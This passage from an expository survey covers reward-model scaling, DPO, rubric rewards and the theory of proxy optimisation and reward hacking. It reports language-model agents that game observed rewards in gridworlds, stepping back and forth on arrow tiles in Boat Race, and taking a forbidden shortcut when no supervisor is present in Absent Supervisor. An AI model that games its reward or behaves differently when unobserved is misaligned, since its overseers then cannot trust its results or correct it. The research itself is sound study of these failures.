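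Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured that gain for creative writing. Their reward models are *generative*, meaning that a language model receives two stories and outputs "A" or "B" instead of a score. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label other pairs, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels, and used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

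They rated the policies' stories on the Elo scale familiar from chess, with the gold judge deciding each match. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. These are the highest ratings reached with judges that answered without writing out any reasoning:

| Policy size | Judge size | Highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1488 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1549 |
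| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1719 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1736 |

Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one helped almost as much as doubling the size of the policy. Across all the runs with such judges, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and each doubling of policy size with a gain of about 176. The experiment tested few combinations of sizes, so these figures should not be treated as a general rule. The results do show that using a judge larger than the policy it trains can be useful.

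The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved on the gain from more comparisons also depends on how far the policy moves. In full, the gain in true reward in their idealised model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the ceiling rises in proportion to d, much like the early part of Gao's best-of-n curve. Once K is the larger, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling. Ignoring p, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by only about 3%.

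The bound holds however the designers fit the proxy, so a larger network can't exceed it within this theoretical model. But the model assumes that each reply's true reward is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about similar replies. Pretrained features are useful because similar replies have similar rewards, which the theory doesn't account for. The experiments used pretrained models and still showed the same slow growth at all three proxy sizes. For the two smaller proxies, it persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a curve proportional to log M fitted nearly as well as one proportional to the square root of log M.

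A team with a few hundred comparisons should collect more before moving to a larger reward model. A team with a hundred thousand would probably gain more from a larger pretrained model than from more data, unless its comparisons all cover the same kind of reply.

### How a network finds the right feature

Experiments with size don't reveal what the extra training or capacity is doing inside the network. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed a case simple enough to work out in full. Each input x is a list of D independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on a single weighted sum of them:

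r(x) = f(θ·x).

A two-layer network has to learn both the feature θ and the function f that maps it to the reward. It learns from noisy rewards instead of comparisons.

The analysis also includes what happens after the reward is learned. When policy training maximises reward minus a penalty of τ times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/τ),

where π₀ is the starting policy. The *temperature* τ sets how strongly the policy favours high rewards. A lower temperature means harder optimisation, and it makes errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter more. The researchers therefore weight the training examples in the same exponential way, so that the network concentrates on the outputs the policy will favour.

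Learning happens in two stages. In the first, some of the network's units turn from random starting directions towards θ. The number of examples this needs grows at least in proportion to D, and faster if the feature can be detected in the rewards only through complicated statistics. The proof requires a temperature above a fixed threshold. The researchers argue that below this threshold, a few misleading examples with high rewards could dominate training before the network has found the feature.

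In the second stage, the network keeps its features fixed and learns the curve f, now at a lower temperature if the designers wish. The bound on the true reward lost includes a term for having too few examples. If f has an ordinary rounded peak, that term is proportional to

τ^(−1.375) × n^(−1/4),

where n is the number of examples. Halving the temperature therefore takes about 45 times as many examples to keep the term constant, even before counting another factor that depends on how well the examples cover the new policy's outputs. This is an upper bound, so the real cost may be much lower. The bound gets worse when the weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model, because training then concentrates on whatever that model happened to score highly.

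A pretrained language model that already represents the right feature can effectively skip most of the first stage. The second stage is still necessary, and how accurate it must be depends on how hard the designers plan to optimise.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by running the formula for the best policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

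r(x) = τ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + a constant.

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons. The policy's architecture therefore limits the rewards it can represent, as in the earlier example with three responses and one parameter.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when a separate reward model does better. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, and they judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

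| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | A separate reward model does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both classes allow the same rewards |

In the second row, the separate reward model is exactly right, so policy training can search for the best policy the network can represent. DPO searches instead for the policy whose implied reward best matches the comparisons, which can be a different policy. In the third row, a reward model that is too small loses information that the policy could have used. Engineers have trained large policies with small reward models. In 2022, for example, OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, as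 Shi and colleagues note.

When the reward model and policy classes match and neither contains the truth, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. It collects comparisons of the current policy's own replies, so its errors shrink on the replies the policy produces now rather than on those it produced at the start of training.

With limited data, a separate reward model can have an advantage over DPO even if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word replies, in which the reward for the first word depends on only k of its D features. A reward model scores the finished reply, so it only has to find those k features. A policy chooses the first word before the second, so its probabilities must also account for what is likely to follow. They therefore depend on both the reward and the starting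 model's probabilities for the second word, and may involve all D features. To reach a given accuracy, the reward model needs a number of comparisons proportional to k log D, while DPO needs a number proportional to D. With k = 5 and D = 1,000, these numbers are about 35 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

Their experiments, with a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory where it makes a clear prediction. The separate reward model did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of replies for quality or safety, separate reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO did. The models were very small by current standards, and the two-word task is a deliberately favourable case, so the experiments don't show how large the advantage would be in a modern chatbot.

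Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao's formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

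### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model can write out its reasoning before it chooses between two replies. This seems a natural way to use a language model's knowledge, and it works on fixed test sets. In the creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt, and trained direct-answer judges to copy the gold judge's verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct-answer judges did.

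Reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than direct-answer judges. In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by direct-answer judges reached a higher gold rating, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. In five of the eight, the estimated uncertainty range for the difference excluded zero. By the end of training, policies with direct-answer judges had fallen an average of 60 points from their best rating, compared with 130 for those with reasoning judges. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. One that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

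The larger policies' ratings also peaked sooner under reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating around step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The reason is unclear. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked, and their larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps.

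Reasoning may not explain these results, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method. The gold judge was itself a direct-answer model from the same family, so it may have favoured judges like itself. When a different and larger model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the direct-answer side's story 42 times, which is close to chance. The winning stories also had an obvious fault, since in one setting 94% of the best direct-answer policy's outputs began with the same line. The gold judge could not penalise this repetition because it compares two stories for one prompt at a time.

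The results show that a designer who picks a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set may pick the worse one for training, as Tien and colleagues found with robots. They don't establish that reasoning makes a bad reward.

### Rubrics and the return of hand-chosen features

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for a good reply. For a medical question, it might include "advises calling an ambulance" and "uses plain language". A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and a program combines the results:

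R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

A rubric reward is a linear reward like the coffee robot's, except that a language model measures the features. A weighted sum of nearness and speed could not express that people mind a robot only when it is both close and fast, but a rubric can include "slows down near people" as a single criterion. Adding a missing feature takes one sentence instead of new hardware or thousands of comparisons, and anyone can see the weights and dispute them.

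Designers often set the weights by judgement, giving more points to essential criteria than to optional ones, or let a language model propose weights along with the criteria. They can also fit the weights to comparisons, but this brings back omitted-variable bias, and a criterion may get a large weight because it tends to accompany something the rubric leaves out.

A criterion's stated weight can differ greatly from its influence on training. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt's replies from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose "advises calling an ambulance" has a weight of 5 and "uses plain language" has a weight of 1. If every reply advises calling an ambulance and half use plain language, only plain language affects the training signal for that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes this signal as strong as it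 would be if plain language had a weight of 5.

Raychev and colleagues found a case of this in their own training of reasoning judges. A judge earned one point for a correct verdict and a second if most of its verdicts were correct with the two stories in either order. On paper, consistency counted as much as accuracy. But within each group the bonus doubled every correct verdict's reward together, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling:

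(2a − 2ā)/(2s) = (a − ā)/s,

where a is the reward without the bonus, ā its average and s its standard deviation. The bonus had practically no effect. Researchers now study the combination of rubric scores as a problem in itself, for example in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

Policies can also exploit rubrics. Ten yes-or-no criteria can produce at most 1,024 different patterns of results, so many very different replies must share each score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all practical rewards compress human aims in this way. A valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey lists rubric grading among the settings in which a policy can learn to exploit the judge by complying selectively, hiding errors or playing on the judge's biases. A language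 model scores each criterion, so every feature in the weighted sum is a learned reward with its own errors.

A rubric is still easier to correct than a reasoning judge, which may apply different criteria or weights each time it compares two replies. A designer who noticed that 94% of the stories began with the same line could add a weighted criterion against that opening the same day, whereas correcting the judge would take new training data. Either fix requires someone to read the stories and notice the fault.

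## What optimisation does with wrong weights and missing terms

Nobody knows exactly how much weight a rubric should give to "uses plain language", and every rubric leaves something out. How much true reward is lost depends on the size of these errors and on what else the policy could do. When the reward is linear, a single diagram can show both factors.

### The extreme point of the achievable set

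Suppose the office opens a corridor that gives the coffee robot a third route.

| Route | Minutes | Seconds near people | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 2 | 15 | −5 |
| Corridor | 3 | 4 | −3.8 |
| Outside | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Each route is a point on a graph with minutes on one axis and seconds near people on the other. If a robot chooses between routes at random, its average totals lie inside or on the edges of the triangle that the points form. The triangle is therefore the set of feature expectations that the robot can achieve. With more features and policies, it becomes a many-sided solid, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) calls the feature expectations polytope. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

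A policy's return is w·μ(π), so policies with equal returns lie on a straight line at right angles to w, or on a plane if there are three features. Finding the best policy means pushing that line in the direction of w as far as it can go while still touching the set. The last point it touches is the optimum, which always lies on the boundary, usually at a corner. Haug and colleagues use this fact in their proof about teaching risk. Optimisation selects the most extreme achievable behaviour in the direction of whatever weights the designers supply.

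With the true weights of −1 and −0.2, the best route is the corridor. As with two routes, a wrong weight does no harm unless it crosses a threshold, and the corridor stays the best for any penalty between 0.09 and 0.25 per second near people. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler case, in which an agent's reward is its position multiplied by a number c. The agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so an error in c matters only if it changes the sign. The policy changes abruptly at such thresholds. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small extra reward for one of them can make it the only optimal choice.

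A jump in behaviour need not be a jump in regret. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the proxy's, and let π* and π̂ be the best policies for each. The regret is

w·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) = (w − ŵ)·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) + ŵ·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)).

The last term cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under ŵ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

regret ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ × D,

where D is again the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. For the three routes, D is about 15.1. A proxy with a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.2 has a weight error of 0.15, so its regret is at most 2.3. The robot takes the kitchen route, and its actual regret is 1.2. If the true penalty were 0.1 and the proxy's 0.09, the robot would still switch from the corridor to the kitchen, but it would lose only 0.1.

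Doubling every weight in a proxy leaves the best policy unchanged, so designers should put the proxy and true weights on the same scale before comparing them. An omitted feature has a proxy weight of zero in the formula, so its whole true weight counts as error. The bound also loosens as D grows, and D grows with a longer horizon because the discounted sum of a feature between 0 and 1 can reach 1/(1 − γ).

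### Four attributes that share a budget

The three routes form a shape with sharp corners, so small errors usually do no harm. Many real trade-offs are smoother. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100.

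Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a utility of 20. Optimising a linear proxy with weights ŵ leads to the state 10ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the furthest point in the direction of ŵ. The true utility there is ten times the sum of the weights, divided by the length of ŵ.

| Proxy weights | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
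| (2, 1, 1, 1) | (7.6, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8) | 18.9 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | (8.7, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9) | 17.3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| (4, 1, 1, 1) | (9.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3) | 16.1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |

Doubling one weight reduces utility by only about 5%. Tripling it reduces utility exactly as much as omitting one attribute, so an omission is not automatically worse than a wrong weight. In this example, the loss depends only on the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones. Omitting two attributes makes that angle large, and a single wrong weight would have to be about 6.5 times too big to cause the same loss.

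Whether 14.1 is a bad result depends on where the system started. Suppose it began with posts in chronological order, at (2, 2, 6, 6), with low revenue and engagement but a diverse and healthy community, for a utility of 16. The designers then optimise the sum of revenue and engagement, the easiest attributes to measure, and both rise at the same pace. At first the system uses spare capacity, since the squares add up to only 80. By (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), utility has reached 19.5 and no attribute has got worse. The system then raises revenue and engagement further by reducing diversity and well-being, which still increases utility until all four attributes reach 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. Designers who surveyed their users halfway through would have found the proxy working extremely well.

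### When an omission is certain to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about proxies that leave out at least one attribute. They assume that utility rises with every attribute, that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and that every attribute uses up some of a shared resource.

By the first theorem, if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

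That can be harmless if the lowest value isn't very low. The second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, however bad, optimising any such proxy eventually brings the true utility down to that level, provided two conditions hold:

- For every level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact, which here means that it has no gaps at its edge and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.
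- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level u.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every proxy of this kind. It holds, for instance, when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources. More precisely, three assumptions are together sufficient for it. Utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The resources needed per unit increase in any attribute never fall below some fixed amount. The utility gained per unit of resource never increases as an attribute grows, and it shrinks towards zero. The result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm.

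Many ordinary settings break these conditions. In the recommendation example, setting a minimum of zero for each attribute stops the loss at 14.1. If a coffee robot's proxy ignores how neatly it parks, the office can end up losing only neat parking. Some attributes don't compete. Smoother driving usually keeps the cup more level, so optimising a proxy that measures only smoothness may improve both. Others are perfect substitutes. If an accountant can move money between two equally useful budgets, optimising a proxy that counts only the first will drain the second, but nobody is worse off. Designers can also stop early or update the proxy, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed proxy and unlimited optimisation.

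The theorem is most worrying for omitted attributes that have no natural lower limit and that a system can trade for something it measures. Public trust and bystander safety are plausible examples.

### A proxy that includes everything

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies when it is harmful to maximise a proxy, such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might also respond to every attribute but combine them too simply.

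*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded and that both the true utility and the proxy rise with every attribute. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Under these assumptions, some proxy drives true utility down to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

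In the recommendation example, the theorem implies that a proxy that rewards all four attributes can do worse than one that ignores two of them. The state (10, 0, 0, 0), which has a utility of 10, is on the frontier because any gain in another attribute would reduce revenue. Weights of (100, 1, 1, 1) come close to this outcome, with a final utility of 10.3. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

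The frontier limits the damage. An agent with such a proxy never gives up some of one attribute without gaining more of another, and it can reach the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape. The theorem proves only that bad proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no probability that training would produce one.

The same caution applies to their results on accuracy. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and its proxy values three of the four possible settings correctly. The fourth makes two trains crash, but the proxy gives it the highest value. They prove that in a continuous world, a proxy can be arbitrarily accurate on almost all states and still peak at the worst one. Their construction adds a thin spike to the true utility at that state, and they admit that this isn't a natural function for a training process to learn.

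*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares optimising a wrong reward with doing nothing useful. A humanoid robot with an untrained policy network would fall over and lie there harmlessly. A supremely capable robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper studies settings in which nearly all outcomes have close to zero true reward and the helpless robot's outcome has much more. Under these conditions, a fixed reward based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

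The agent in their model knows its environment and finds the exact optimum of its reward. The coffee robot falls far short of this, and its worst available route is only slightly worse than its best. The size of the set of outcomes an agent can achieve matters as much as the error in its reward.

### Which proxies can be hacked

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies rule it out completely. They call two rewards hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other.

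Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1:

- A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the second option is worth twice as much.
- A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

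Wrong weights have similar effects. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. For example, if the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

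This is because both returns are linear functions of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If their directions differ within the achievable set, then from any point in its interior some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those policies still fill some volume. A finite list of policies has no volume, and if at least two of them behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A designer who only has to choose among ten finished policies is therefore in a better position than one who trains a policy freely.

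By this definition, nearly every proxy in use is hackable, but that is a much weaker claim than it sounds. A proxy counts as hackable if a change of policy can lower the proxy reward while raising the true reward, as well as the reverse. A dishwashing robot's proxy is therefore hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. No training run would find that policy, and missing it does no harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest measuring how likely training is to reach the policies that the proxy misranks. They also recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

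### Why true reward rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain what happens as a policy approaches the proxy's optimum. They give each state-action pair its own feature, so even a neural network's reward is linear in these features.

Suppose the coffee robot has ten working hours a day to divide between delivering coffee and collecting dirty cups. An hour of delivery is really worth 1 and an hour of collection 2, but the proxy swaps these weights. At first the robot spends two hours on each task and is idle for the other six.

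| Stage | Delivering | Collecting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All ten hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy's optimum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Training follows the path on which the proxy rises fastest. While the robot has idle hours, that path adds two hours of delivery for each hour of collection, and both rewards rise. More generally, the true reward rises during this first stage whenever the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the idle hours run out, the path reaches the boundary of the achievable set. The robot can then raise the proxy only by replacing collection with delivery, which lowers the true reward.

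Hitting a boundary doesn't always make the true reward fall. If the proxy's weights were 1 and 1.5, the best swap would be towards collection, and the true reward would keep rising to its maximum of 20. The true reward starts falling only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line pointing straight out of the boundary. With the weights reversed, those angles are 37 and 18 degrees, and with weights of 1 and 1.5 they are 7 and 11 degrees. The second angle shrinks as training continues along the boundary, so further optimisation becomes riskier.

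To find out how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small decision problems of four types, including gridworlds and random networks of states. For each problem, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as true and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on a contrived environment. But designers don't make proxies by blending random rewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the effect will occur in real projects.

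Responding to a blog post that summarises *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth raised the more basic objection that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. Optimising a proxy that is nearly right everywhere does little harm, as with the nearly linear rewards that Abbeel and Ng considered, but in the well-known failures the proxy breaks down completely outside familiar conditions. When the British paid for dead snakes, for example, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer had anything to do with the number in the wild.

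The research team conceded much of this in one reply. Their angle weights every state and action equally, including ones that almost never occur, so designers can't calculate it from recordings of familiar behaviour. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models follows anything like the fastest path through the achievable set.

### Nine wrong proxies in simulation

Pan and colleagues wrote nine wrong proxies for four simulated tasks harder than these: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each proxy, they trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, then measured the true reward.

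| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Type of error | True reward fell in larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
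| Epidemic | Cost of illness too small | Weight | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weight | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces financial cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that used the wrong concept or scope. This suggests designers should spend more time looking for missing or substituted terms than fine-tuning weights.

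The count makes the pattern look more secure than it is. The table records only what happened as the policies grew larger. When Pan and colleagues instead trained a policy for longer on the *Riverraid* proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward first rose and then fell. With that case included, two of the four wrong weights did harm. The sizes of the errors also aren't comparable, since nobody can say how wrong a weight must be to equal the error of replacing commuting time with speed.

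The traffic case shows how a larger policy network can make things worse. Cars on a slip road have to join a busy highway, and the policy controls some of them. Smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. If one car merges with 20 others and they all drive at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays on the slip road and the others drive at 20, the average is about 19. Stopping the car therefore raises the proxy, average speed, even though its passengers never get to work.

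A larger network can represent more policies, so the achievable set is wider and its most extreme point can be somewhere entirely new. This also explains why several of the losses were sudden. Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they gave policies other advantages. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More frequent testing for infections in the epidemic task did the same, though it lowered the true reward only slightly.

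A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards offered little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. It was clearly positive in most cases where hacking occurred. It was lower late in training than early on, but still high. Only one traffic proxy, which used average speed, had a negative correlation.

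Two of the five failures depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger policy imposed restrictions before infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, and the policy failed only because early restrictions are politically unpopular. In the diabetes task, the larger policy gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Many patients would call that a success, but the policy failed because the extra insulin, at 32 cents a unit, cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

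A proxy can omit the game score without causing harm, as the one for *Riverraid* did. It rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the score rose with survival. Even here, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot.

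### Language model agents in small gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models use their knowledge of the world to recognise what a crude reward was meant to achieve. They used text versions of some small grid tasks from 2017. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

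In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns its observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also collect this reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back. A hidden reward measures the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models went back and forth, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

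Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find the nearest points at once, and training reinforces that habit before they complete a lap. Their scores suggest that the proxy is also part of the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model, completed laps without any training on the task and received a hidden reward of 48.4 but an observed reward of only 24.1. The proxy therefore gives almost the same reward for laps as for going back and forth, while the true reward differs by nearly 50. When a proxy omits what distinguishes two policies, even a perfect optimiser won't reliably select the right one.

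Stating the goal partly makes up for what is missing. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a model that doesn't reason at length, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was still less than half the reasoning model's hidden reward without the instruction.

In a second task, Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to use it. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut without training on the task, earning an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4. The Qwen2.5 models learned to do the same when trained on the observed reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this behaviour but didn't prevent it, and neither a longer memory of past moves nor more detailed credit for individual steps made any difference.

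Here, however, greater size did not lower the true (hidden) reward. Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a hidden reward of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a hidden reward of about 25 and an observed reward of about 40, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. The larger model still used the forbidden shortcut, but it was better at the rest of the task, which raised both rewards.

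## How a longer horizon changes the cost of reward errors

A robot trained on a slightly wrong reward can lose a little at every step, so a longer horizon raises the total it can lose. The average loss per step gets worse only if the longer horizon changes what the robot does. The most damaging change happens when the robot settles in a state that reward overvalues.

### A limit on the total loss

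As with a nearly linear reward, a proxy that is within e of the true reward at every step can misjudge any policy's return by at most e/(1 − γ). The policy that maximises the proxy therefore has

regret ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers a learner with the wrong discount factor. For e = 0.01, the limits are:

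| γ | Horizon in steps | Largest regret | Largest regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |

The last column is the regret multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns a discounted total into an average per step. This average is 2e at every horizon. The robot with the longest horizon can lose 100 times as much as the one with the shortest, but over 100 times as many steps, so accumulation alone doesn't make its behaviour worse in a typical minute.

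A policy can actually lose this much. Suppose the coffee robot can park in two places whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and the proxy scores both at 0.50. If the robot chooses the worse place and never leaves, it loses 0.02 at every step. Because it stays put, the proxy overestimates its reward by the same 0.01 each time. If it kept moving, it would also encounter underestimates, which would partly cancel the overestimates.

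The bound uses the largest error in any state, and that state may be the one where the robot stays.

### When it pays to keep the coffee

Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example of this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In terms of the coffee robot, the states are:

- waiting for an order, with a true reward of 0 per step
- holding a full cup, with a true reward of −1 per step because the coffee is cooling
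- delivering the cup, with a true reward of 20.

At each step while the robot waits, an order arrives with probability 0.01. When one arrives, the robot fills a cup. It can deliver the cup at the next step or hold it for any number of steps, and it goes back to waiting after the delivery. The proxy reward is correct for waiting and delivering, but it gives +1 instead of −1 for each step with a full cup, perhaps because the reward model has learned the value of having a full cup rather than the reward for it.

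Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step, so their example has no discount factor. Adding one takes a little algebra. Let V be the return from the moment the robot holds a cup, if it delivers every cup promptly, and let W be the return from waiting. If h is the reward for a step with a full cup, then

V = h + γ(20 + γW) and W = γ(0.01V + 0.99W).

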